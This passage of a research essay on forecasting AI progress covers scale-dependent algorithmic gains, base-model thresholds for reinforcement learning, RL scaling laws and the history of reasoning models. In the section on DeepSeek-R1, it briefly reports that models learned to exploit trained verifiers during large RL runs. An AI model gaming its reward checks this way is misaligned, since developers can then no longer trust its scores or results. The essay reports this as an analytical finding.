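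The team then tested several methods on small GPT-2-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain, where a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
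| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows change in the direction the theory predicts, but neither method beats the baseline, and the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. The supposedly compute-independent gains fell by a similar or larger amount, so that label doesn't fit well. The sparse-attention result is also inconsistent. On the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain above 1 by the study's definition.

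Sanderson and colleagues tested two compute-dependent methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, so a published criticism that they tested only the first is incorrect. But they ran no experiments on the Transformer's advantage over its predecessors or on mixture-of-experts, and these account for most of the large gains in Josephson's argument.

Multi-query attention is also a poor test case. It saves memory by making attention heads share keys and values. Its purpose is to make finished models run faster, and nobody expected it to lower the loss. In the original 2019 experiments on small models, it already cut the decoder's time to generate each token about twelvefold. An engineer could have predicted larger savings in larger models by calculating how much memory the keys and values would take up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as accepting slightly worse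 quality at a given text length to make much longer texts practical.

The more important objection concerns prediction. Even if a method's benefit grows with scale, researchers may be able to forecast the growth from small runs, in which case a weak or negative result at small scale is no obstacle. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP or less, about ten million times below today's frontier runs. The smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and by Sanderson and colleagues' own estimate it was already at least twenty times more efficient than its best rival. That is hard to square with the idea that the largest advances need large compute to validate. (These are unusually big single advances, though, and big advances are probably the easiest to spot early.)

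Josephson responds to Tom Davidson's related argument that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. At the leading companies, Josephson says, a "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. If so, these companies can see crossovers coming before forecasters who rely on published small-scale results can.

Lourie and colleagues tested fairly directly whether small runs can predict results at larger scale. The original Transformer applied its normalisation layers after each block's main computation (post-norm), while later models apply them before it (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues tried to reach the same conclusion from models with 4 and 34 million parameters, and checked it against models with 134 million. They trained hundreds of models with randomly chosen settings, using as much compute in total as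 a handful of billion-parameter runs.

Within the range they tested, pre-norm scaled better, which is correct. Beyond that range, pre-norm stayed ahead if both methods' curves were assumed to have the same floor, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each curve had its own. Far enough out, the power-law term nearly vanishes, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the estimated floors. Those estimates varied greatly from sample to sample, even with 128 runs at each of four model sizes. A shared floor is the more natural assumption, because the floor is meant to reflect the text and not the model, but the data from small models can't confirm it.

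Poor tuning can also create a false crossover because it hurts small models most. Among randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. A method that is hard to tune therefore looks bad in small models and seems to catch up as models grow, even if it would improve with scale no faster than other methods when well tuned. Post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm, which may partly explain why its extrapolated curve was better.

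In the same experiments, well-tuned scaling laws held up over about one order of magnitude in model size. The crossover in the worked example, at 9 × 10^21 FLOP, is about four orders of magnitude in compute above a test at 10^18. If parameters and training text grow equally, that is a gap of about two orders of magnitude in model size. Small runs can probably show that a new method is gaining on an old one, but they are probably not enough to predict the year of the crossover. A company that adds a few medium-sized runs can do better.

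### Gains that shrink with scale

Small tests can also overstate a method's advantage. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a study of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage of a newer family of optimisers shrank as models grew. The ranking of optimisers also changed with the length of training, so a short run can mislead even at the right model size. The survey recommends testing over a grid of model sizes and amounts of training text per parameter.

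Better data is the largest candidate for an improvement that pays off only at large scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because models trained on different text have different strengths, they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent.

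The two studies cover different periods, so this result challenges the view that architecture supplied most of the progress less directly than it may seem to. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their period excludes the switch to the Transformer, the biggest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Gundlach and colleagues put the data gain at threefold at most and left it out of their total because it was so uncertain. Adding a twelvefold data gain to that total would lower the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 68%, if the gain were just as large at 2023 levels of compute.

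Data filtering may well help less at large scale. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from useful text even when poor text is mixed in. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which worsens its performance. Forethought cites a study claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues work on models, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from failing. The method gives such work no credit at 10^19 FLOP because runs of that size rarely need it.

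A forecaster who treats 12.0 and 3.7 as constants and applies them to a frontier run could thus be wrong in both directions. The data experiments are also harder to extrapolate from than the architecture experiments, because loss is a poor guide to ability when the training data changes.

### Whether researchers find what they are scaling towards

Gundlach and colleagues' results could mean that good algorithms are by nature the kind that need scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how far AI could speed up its own development, write down an extreme version of this view:

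capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

Here "algorithms" stands for the quality of the best known methods. Better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would stall at the square of the compute level, however many ideas researchers had. Under the more usual assumption that capability = algorithms × compute, new ideas would keep helping indefinitely.

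But Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation of the historical pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up. A team that expects ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will use it well, and the means to check them, while a team with a fixed budget would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. On this account, the 88% reflects what the industry sought during a decade of rapid growth, and it could fall if growth slowed.

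Anthropic credits its recent models more to algorithms than to larger training runs, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. This evidence is weak, because the methods are secret and finding them may still have taken large experiments.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts if compute growth slows. If good methods inherently need scale, jumps from new methods should become rarer, because fewer methods would reach their crossover. If researchers find the kind of methods they look for, jumps could continue at a fixed level of compute, and the size of the largest run would not help predict them. Forethought argues that while compute keeps growing, scale-dependent methods get easier to discover, since their lead over a well-tuned rival keeps widening. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin today. This somewhat limits how long a method can go unnoticed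 after its crossover, and so how large a gain can build up before somebody tries the method.

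## Judging from a base model whether reinforcement learning will work

How much a model gains from RL depends heavily on how good it was beforehand. Developers of reasoning models mostly run RL on mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

### Why a base model has to succeed sometimes

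With GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the average for the group:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − mean(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. (The same happens when every attempt succeeds.)

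If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 47% | 100 |
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 33 |

Small improvements in a base model can move it a long way down this table. In the ten-step example from Schaeffer and colleagues, raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% increases the share of problems that give a useful signal from 6% to 84%. This is the simplest reason to expect a viability threshold for RL.

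A base model's average score isn't enough to tell whether reinforcement learning will work. Suppose two models both average 1% on a set of problems. The first has a 1% chance of solving each problem, while the second always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Training gets a signal from a problem when some attempts succeed and others fail. With 64 attempts per problem, that happens on about 47% of the problems for the first model and on none for the second.

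A low success rate also makes learning slow to start. In the simplest mathematical case, the model chooses between a right and a wrong strategy and picks the right one with probability p. Following the gradient of the expected reward then gives

dp/dt ∝ p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, the time a model takes to leave its starting level is proportional to 1/p, so a model that starts at 0.1% stays near zero about ten times as long as one that starts at 1%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes the same plateau and rapid improvement under RL in a more detailed model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, helps from the start because it gives feedback on every step. A developer who stops an RL run during the plateau could wrongly conclude that RL doesn't work.

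### Evidence that some base models are too weak

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct much of a reasoning model's performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. The large model also improved greatly when the researchers trained only an add-on with 0.03% as many parameters, so its gain didn't come from having more parameters to adjust. The researchers think much of the ability was already latent in the large model.

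If a threshold lies between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the models trained on the same amount of text, the training compute needed to reach it is uncertain by a factor of 4.6, or about eleven months of growth at the recent pace of fivefold a year. But these models were trained by imitation rather than RL, and they had already had instruction training. The threshold may also apply only to training on 29 examples. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on many more of R1's solutions, and it did far better than its base model.

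In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and RL. They used chess because chess experiments take little compute and every move can be checked. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

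Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles a model solved after RL. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if loss put the models in exactly the right order, was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL compute and 0.99 at 10^20. Loss predicted scores before RL less well. Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a joint law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

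L is the pretraining loss, C is RL compute and C_ref is a reference level of RL compute, fixed at 10^20 FLOP. The first term gives the score at that level. The second gives the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, which rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. More pretraining therefore gave models a higher score and faster improvement as RL compute increased. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

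This is good evidence that RL depends on the base model, but weaker evidence for a threshold. RL did little for poorly pretrained checkpoints, but f is a smooth curve with no sudden rise. The setup also made a threshold harder to detect. Fine-tuning before RL made rewards more frequent, and the scores exclude the hardest puzzles, where missing rewards would matter most, because the models almost never solved them.

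The jump from GPT-4o to o3 at nearly the same loss is consistent with the chess results, because Shen and colleagues kept the type of training data and the RL method fixed. Under those conditions, loss can rank base models by how well they will do after RL.

### Why no fixed size or loss marks the threshold

RL can work on very small models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints from that run. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. That checkpoint had used about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly a million times less than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well on single attempts as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

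The 18% figure comes from successful runs. From checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds. In one pair of runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training rewards looked almost identical, but the failed run's validation reward reached only 10%, all of it for correct formatting. The best forecast near the threshold is a probability, as with the addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained.

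On the harder MATH benchmark, RL alone did worse than the usual sequence. When Bansal and colleagues quadrupled the base model's size, scores rose before and after RL, but the gain from RL stayed about the same. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text instead made that gain much larger. The larger model took four times the original pretraining compute and the model with added text only 1.2 times, so a forecaster tracking compute would have wrongly expected the larger model to gain more from RL. However, more than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, and some of the gain may come from how closely they resemble the test.

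Model size seems to matter in some settings. *Composition-RL* (2026), which combines existing training problems into new ones, reports that the method's benefit in mathematics grew from 3.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model to 14.3% for a 30-billion-parameter model. But the largest model is a mixture of experts that performed worse than the 14-billion-parameter one, so it may have gained more partly because it had more room to improve.

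*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) provides the clearest argument against a fixed threshold. The researchers trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic word problems so that they could control what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20.

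RL worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence". Training there raised the share of harder problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. The models also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost always failed before. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made single attempts more reliable but didn't increase the number of problems solved within 128 attempts.

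Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of very simple problems set in a second, rarer context, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL failed to carry skills over to that context when these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. Two base models of the same size and nearly the same loss could therefore respond very differently to the same RL.

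The threshold also depends on how much compute a developer is willing to use. A model with 30 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt uses about 6 × 10^14 FLOP each time, at two operations per parameter per token. One success then takes about 6 × 10^16 FLOP on average at a success rate of 1%, and 6 × 10^18 at 0.01%. With 10^24 FLOP for attempts, the developer would get about 17 million successes at the 1% rate and 170,000 at the 0.01% rate. A large company may therefore find RL expensive but feasible at a success rate that makes it hopeless for a university group.

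The number of attempts per problem matters less than it appears to in the table. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 attempts with 64 and found that both led to about the same final accuracy, but 5 used much less compute. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts on one problem give an average of 0.47 groups with at least one success, while splitting them into groups of five across about 13 problems gives 0.63.

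How often the base model already finds a good answer is a more useful predictor than its size or loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls the probability that a base model gives to high-quality answers its coverage. It argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, and that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, models that solved more problems within a fixed number of attempts before RL generally also solved more after it. Measuring this requires a suitable prompt, because base models often ignore instructions. Bansal and colleagues gave their models eight worked examples, while Yue and colleagues gave none.

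### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them reliable

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models to solve new problems or makes them solve familiar ones more consistently. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark's expected pass@k is the average of this chance over all its problems.

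RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version solved. They concluded that current RL methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning, but left open whether much longer training would.

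One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model with many attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and finds that RL then helps at every number of attempts (k). This probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck.

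When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a base model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose, but when supervised fine-tuning came first, as it usually does, pass@32 fell slightly during RL. They blame the fine-tuning for this loss of coverage. However, Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics, and coverage still shrank. Pass@32 more likely rose in Bansal's experiment because the small model could solve fewer of the problems to begin with, so it had more to gain.

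Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same RL-trained model could gain coverage on one benchmark and lose it on another. After RL on mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task its base model rarely solved. On AIME 2024, its pass@1 improved but its pass@1024 fell. They show mathematically that RL can cause both changes in coverage by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems with a success rate of around one in a thousand, so making a rare strategy slightly more common can greatly increase coverage.

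They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each question before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After RL, 12.7% of the answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16. The base model may already have been using some of these strategies occasionally, because a strategy it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

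RL's ability to combine known skills into something new seems to depend on the skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) describes models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had been given in training and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. *OMEGA* (2025) reports less success in other areas of mathematics. RL greatly improved individual skills but brought no gains on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new kind of solution.

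Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, say in a blog post that RL mostly sharpens existing behaviour when answers must be short, training problems are narrow and only the final answer is rewarded. They expect more from RL when models have room to chain basic skills, for instance by checking an answer, finding a mistake and trying again. This is plausible when a model is better at checking solutions than at finding them, since each extra round gives it another chance to succeed.

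Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a benchmark score jump from near zero even when the base model arguably already had the ability being tested. On a task of 30 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts. If RL raises per-step accuracy to 98%, the model succeeds 55% of the time.

### What each answer means for a forecast

If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, a base model's pass@k at large k is a ceiling on the pass@1 it can reach after RL. A developer can measure this as soon as pretraining ends. Scores could jump on a benchmark where the base model solves 5% of problems in one attempt and 80% within 256 attempts, but probably won't on one where it solves almost none even with 256 attempts.

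A forecaster can't infer the size of the jump from the ceiling. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and with all six, pass@1 after training remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Most of the potential gain was still unused, so better RL could produce a second jump from the same base model.

If RL can add abilities, a base model's failure on a benchmark is weaker evidence against a coming jump. Forecasters should therefore also test easier versions of the task and the separate skills it combines. Zhang and colleagues' base model almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, but it occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14, so RL could start there. After RL, problems that were out of reach may be at the edge of what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the model during training. For the same reason, a single test of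 the base model can't show how far several rounds of RL will take it.

On the evidence so far, the base model's pass@k at large k is a reasonable ceiling for pass@1 after a short RL run. Even on BoxNet, where RL clearly widened coverage, pass@1 rose only from 3.8% to 9.9%, well below the base model's pass@1024 of 34%. But that run had 200 training steps, and developers now run RL for thousands.

It is also hard to establish complete failure by sampling. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a group of 64 attempts would contain at least one success 17% of the time, which may well be enough for RL to start working. Failing every problem on a large benchmark is much stronger evidence of complete failure.

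### How far scaling laws for RL extrapolate

Once RL has started to work, its progress can be fairly predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test the following curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

In the fitted curve, R is the share of validation problems solved, C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000, twice the compute used for the fit. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000, about 2.8 times the compute used for the fit.

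The ceiling A depends on the training recipe as well as the base model. Using more precise arithmetic in just the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes do better in short runs but worse in long ones, as happens with pretraining methods. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the curves less stable, so this law can't predict when the initial plateau will end.

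Twofold tests also say little about the long run. Take a run with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, and compare the curve with a straight line in log compute that matches it at C_mid:

| RL compute | Score on the curve | Score on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 40% | 40% |
| 2 × C_mid | 47% | 47% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56% | 63% |
| 100 × C_mid | 60% | 86% |

Cheng and colleagues encountered this problem with real models. They fitted both forms to the first 200 steps of two runs, then checked the fits up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both forms fitted the early data almost perfectly. Later, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for individual programming and planning benchmarks.

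Developers increase RL compute by much more than a factor of two at a time. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. If RL compute grows tenfold a year, a law that holds over a doubling of compute gives less than four months of warning.

Shen and colleagues' chess law also includes the base model, so researchers can use it to compare combinations of pretraining and RL that nobody has tried. It predicts that the best share of compute to spend on RL grows with the total budget, from about 20% at the smallest budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. They tested the law by predicting each run from a fit to the others, which is mostly interpolation, but their projections extend to 10^21 FLOP, beyond anything they trained.

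The longest tested extrapolation comes from video games. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made accurate predictions for RL runs with up to 100 times more compute. They predicted Elo, a rating based on how often one trained agent outscores another, because raw game scores didn't extrapolate well. In the game Craftax, Elo rose by 224 points per tenfold increase in compute, enough for the stronger agent to outscore the weaker one about 78% of the time.

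This suggests that forecasters of language-model RL should also predict an underlying measure of ability, then convert it into benchmark scores. But the agents were small networks that learned from scratch, so we can't learn from them how a base model affects the outcome. Even in Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute. It shrank at one stage, which Zheng and colleagues connect with interference between the skills an agent is learning. They argue against expecting scaling laws to hold in arbitrary RL environments.

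## Estimating when a known method will become usable

A forecaster who can estimate a method's viability threshold can turn the estimate into a date. The procedure goes like this:

1. List methods that researchers have described but that don't yet give a useful gain.
2. Try each method on a series of base models, from weak to strong, and record how much it helps.
3. Estimate the quality a base model needs before the gain becomes useful.
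4. Project the trend in base-model quality to that threshold.
5. State the uncertainty in the threshold and the trend, and work out what it does to the date.

If the best base model today has quality Q, the threshold is T and base models improve by g a year, the wait is

t = (T − Q)/g

In an invented example, the best base model scores 120 on a capability index, and the method needs a model that scores 135 ± 5. If base models gain 8 points a year, the method becomes usable in 1.9 ± 0.6 years. If they gain 15 points a year, it becomes usable in 1.0 ± 0.3 years. The choice of trend matters a lot in practice, because the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year in one period and 14 in another.

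Nobody knows the trend exactly either. If σ_T is the error in the threshold, σ_g is the error in the trend, and the two are independent, the error in the date is roughly

√[(σ_T/g)² + ((T − Q) × σ_g/g²)²]

With a trend of 8 ± 2 points a year, this comes to 0.8 years instead of 0.6. Only the second term, which comes from uncertainty about the trend, grows with the distance to the threshold. In this example the two terms are equal when the gap is 20 points, and beyond that, uncertainty about the trend matters more than uncertainty about the threshold.

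The calculation also assumes that a threshold exists and stays fixed. Many methods never work at any scale. If the ± 5 is one standard deviation, a base model at 140 has an 84% chance of being good enough. A forecaster who gives the method only an even chance of ever working should halve that to 42%. Thresholds also fall as researchers improve a method. If this one falls by 4 points a year while base models gain 8, the gap closes at 12 points a year and the wait shrinks to fifteen months.

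With a long list of methods, it is easier to predict that at least one will work than which one. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of becoming usable within a year, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one becomes usable. They probably aren't independent, because they all depend on the same base models, so the true chance is likely to be lower and the successes are likely to come in clusters.

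### Earlier versions of the proposal

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether they could predict sharp capability gains. The argument that they could rested on seven BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size. The log-probability that models assigned to the correct answer had already been rising smoothly, so a forecaster might use that trend to anticipate the jump in accuracy.

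Critics asked where on the smooth curve anyone should have expected the jump. They also suspected that tasks whose accuracy never jumped had smooth curves too, in which case the curves wouldn't show which tasks were about to jump. After these objections, the remaining claim was that such trends could help predict whether an ability would appear, but not when. One defender proposed a blind test in which someone predicts the large models' results after seeing only those of the small models. Ruan and colleagues later did something close to this with their published formulas.

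Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, had come closer to the procedure a year earlier in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He asks what developers could have built with the ideas of 2020 and 10^12 times more compute. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, so the hypothetical amount is about 10^35 FLOP.

Kokotajlo sketched five designs. One is a game-playing system the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of video games. Another, Amp(GPT-7), is an enormous language model that splits tasks into parts, calls copies of itself to do them, searches the web and writes notes to itself. The other three evolve creatures in a simulated world, search for engineering designs by simulation, and tune rough copies of a scanned brain. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one approach would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution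 did.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines starts from a probability distribution over the compute needed to build transformative AI with the knowledge available in 2020. The median was roughly 10^35 FLOP, which means a 50% probability that this much compute would be enough. Kokotajlo estimates that raising this probability to 80% should move the model's median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

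This argument follows the dating procedure but uses imagination instead of experiments, and Kokotajlo concedes that it is subjective. It gives an upper limit on the threshold rather than an estimate of it. Kokotajlo allotted 10^34 FLOP to training the language model alone. Developers have since built agents that work somewhat like Amp(GPT-7) using models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, although the imagined system was meant to be far more capable. If training compute had to grow by the full factor of 10^12, it would take about 17 years at fivefold annual growth.

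The essayist Gwern is more pessimistic about predicting dates, arguing in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee what a technology will do but almost always get the timing wrong. Visionaries of the 1980s described smartphones and video calls quite accurately, but most made no money from their predictions because they were years too early.

In one of Gwern's examples, Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, says that someone could have built its virtual-reality headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. The procedure therefore gives the earliest date at which a method could work, which may be before anyone tries it.

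Experts can also be wrong about which input is holding a method back. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported fair agreement among colleagues that hardware was not the chief obstacle to human-level AI. Gwern, judging by what deep learning turned out to need, thinks the hardware of the time was too weak by a factor of at least a million. If computing power doubled every two years, a millionfold shortfall would take 40 years to close, until 2010, close to when deep learning took off. But nobody in 1970 had that estimate, and a tenfold error in it would have moved the date by almost seven years.

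Asking researchers whether a method is ready to use doesn't help much, because they have little reason to say that their own field should wait twenty years for better hardware. Gwern thinks a steady trend such as Moore's law can be used to estimate, to within a decade or so, when a method will become usable. He recommends retrying failed ideas from time to time instead of trying to predict the right year.

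### The ingredients of reasoning models

Reasoning models are a good case for applying the procedure retrospectively, because most of their likely ingredients were public years before o1. The idea of training a system on its own successes goes back at least to expert iteration, a 2017 technique in which a fast player learns to imitate a slower, more careful one.

In *STaR* (March 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied a similar loop to language models. Their model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem. They keep the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and repeat with the improved model. When the model fails a problem, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there, so it can also learn from problems it can't yet solve.

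With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the loop reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits after 16 rounds, although the model had started below 1% on two-digit addition. On CommonsenseQA, it reached 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Zelikman and colleagues also wrote that the model must do better than chance before the first round, and that GPT-2 failed to get started even on arithmetic. So by early 2022 there was a published case of this method failing on one base model and working on a better one.

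Trained verifiers, which are models that check whether a solution is correct, date from 2021, when Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used them on school mathematics. In 2022 and 2023, researchers extended the idea to checking individual steps.

Longer written reasoning is about as old. Before *STaR*, researchers were already training models to write intermediate steps in "scratchpads", and others had shown that a few worked examples in the prompt could have a similar effect. The benefit depended on the model. On a logic task called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models of every size scored around the guessing rate of 50% when they answered directly. When Mirac Suzgun and colleagues prompted them to reason first in 2022, scores rose with model size from about 45% to almost 100%. This is close to what step 2 of the procedure requires.

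By December 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* listed *STaR* among the known approaches, along with a follow-up that used agreement between the model's own attempts instead of correct answers. A forecaster could therefore have included the right family of methods among the candidates almost two years before o1.

The difficulty was that the list also contained other things. OpenAI has not published the details of o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a comparable model. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, by applying RL to a strong base model and using simple rules to check the answers and their format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left out trained verifiers because models learned to exploit them in large RL runs.

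*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research ideas developed, records that DeepSeek abandoned trained verifiers and tree search early in the R1 project. Both had looked like natural candidates. Chess programs use tree search, but text offers far more possible continuations than chess does, and limiting the branches to keep the search manageable could leave the model stuck on poor solutions. A forecaster who separately estimated when each method would become usable would have spent much of the effort on parts that R1 didn't need.

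### What the failures suggested

Six months before o1, a careful experiment suggested that RL improved reasoning modestly at best. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared several RL algorithms on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Expert iteration, the simplest algorithm, did best. It raised the GSM8K score from 41% to 48% for the smaller model and from 48% to 53% for the larger one, but stopped helping after two rounds. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models hardly explored beyond the solutions they had learned from supervised training.

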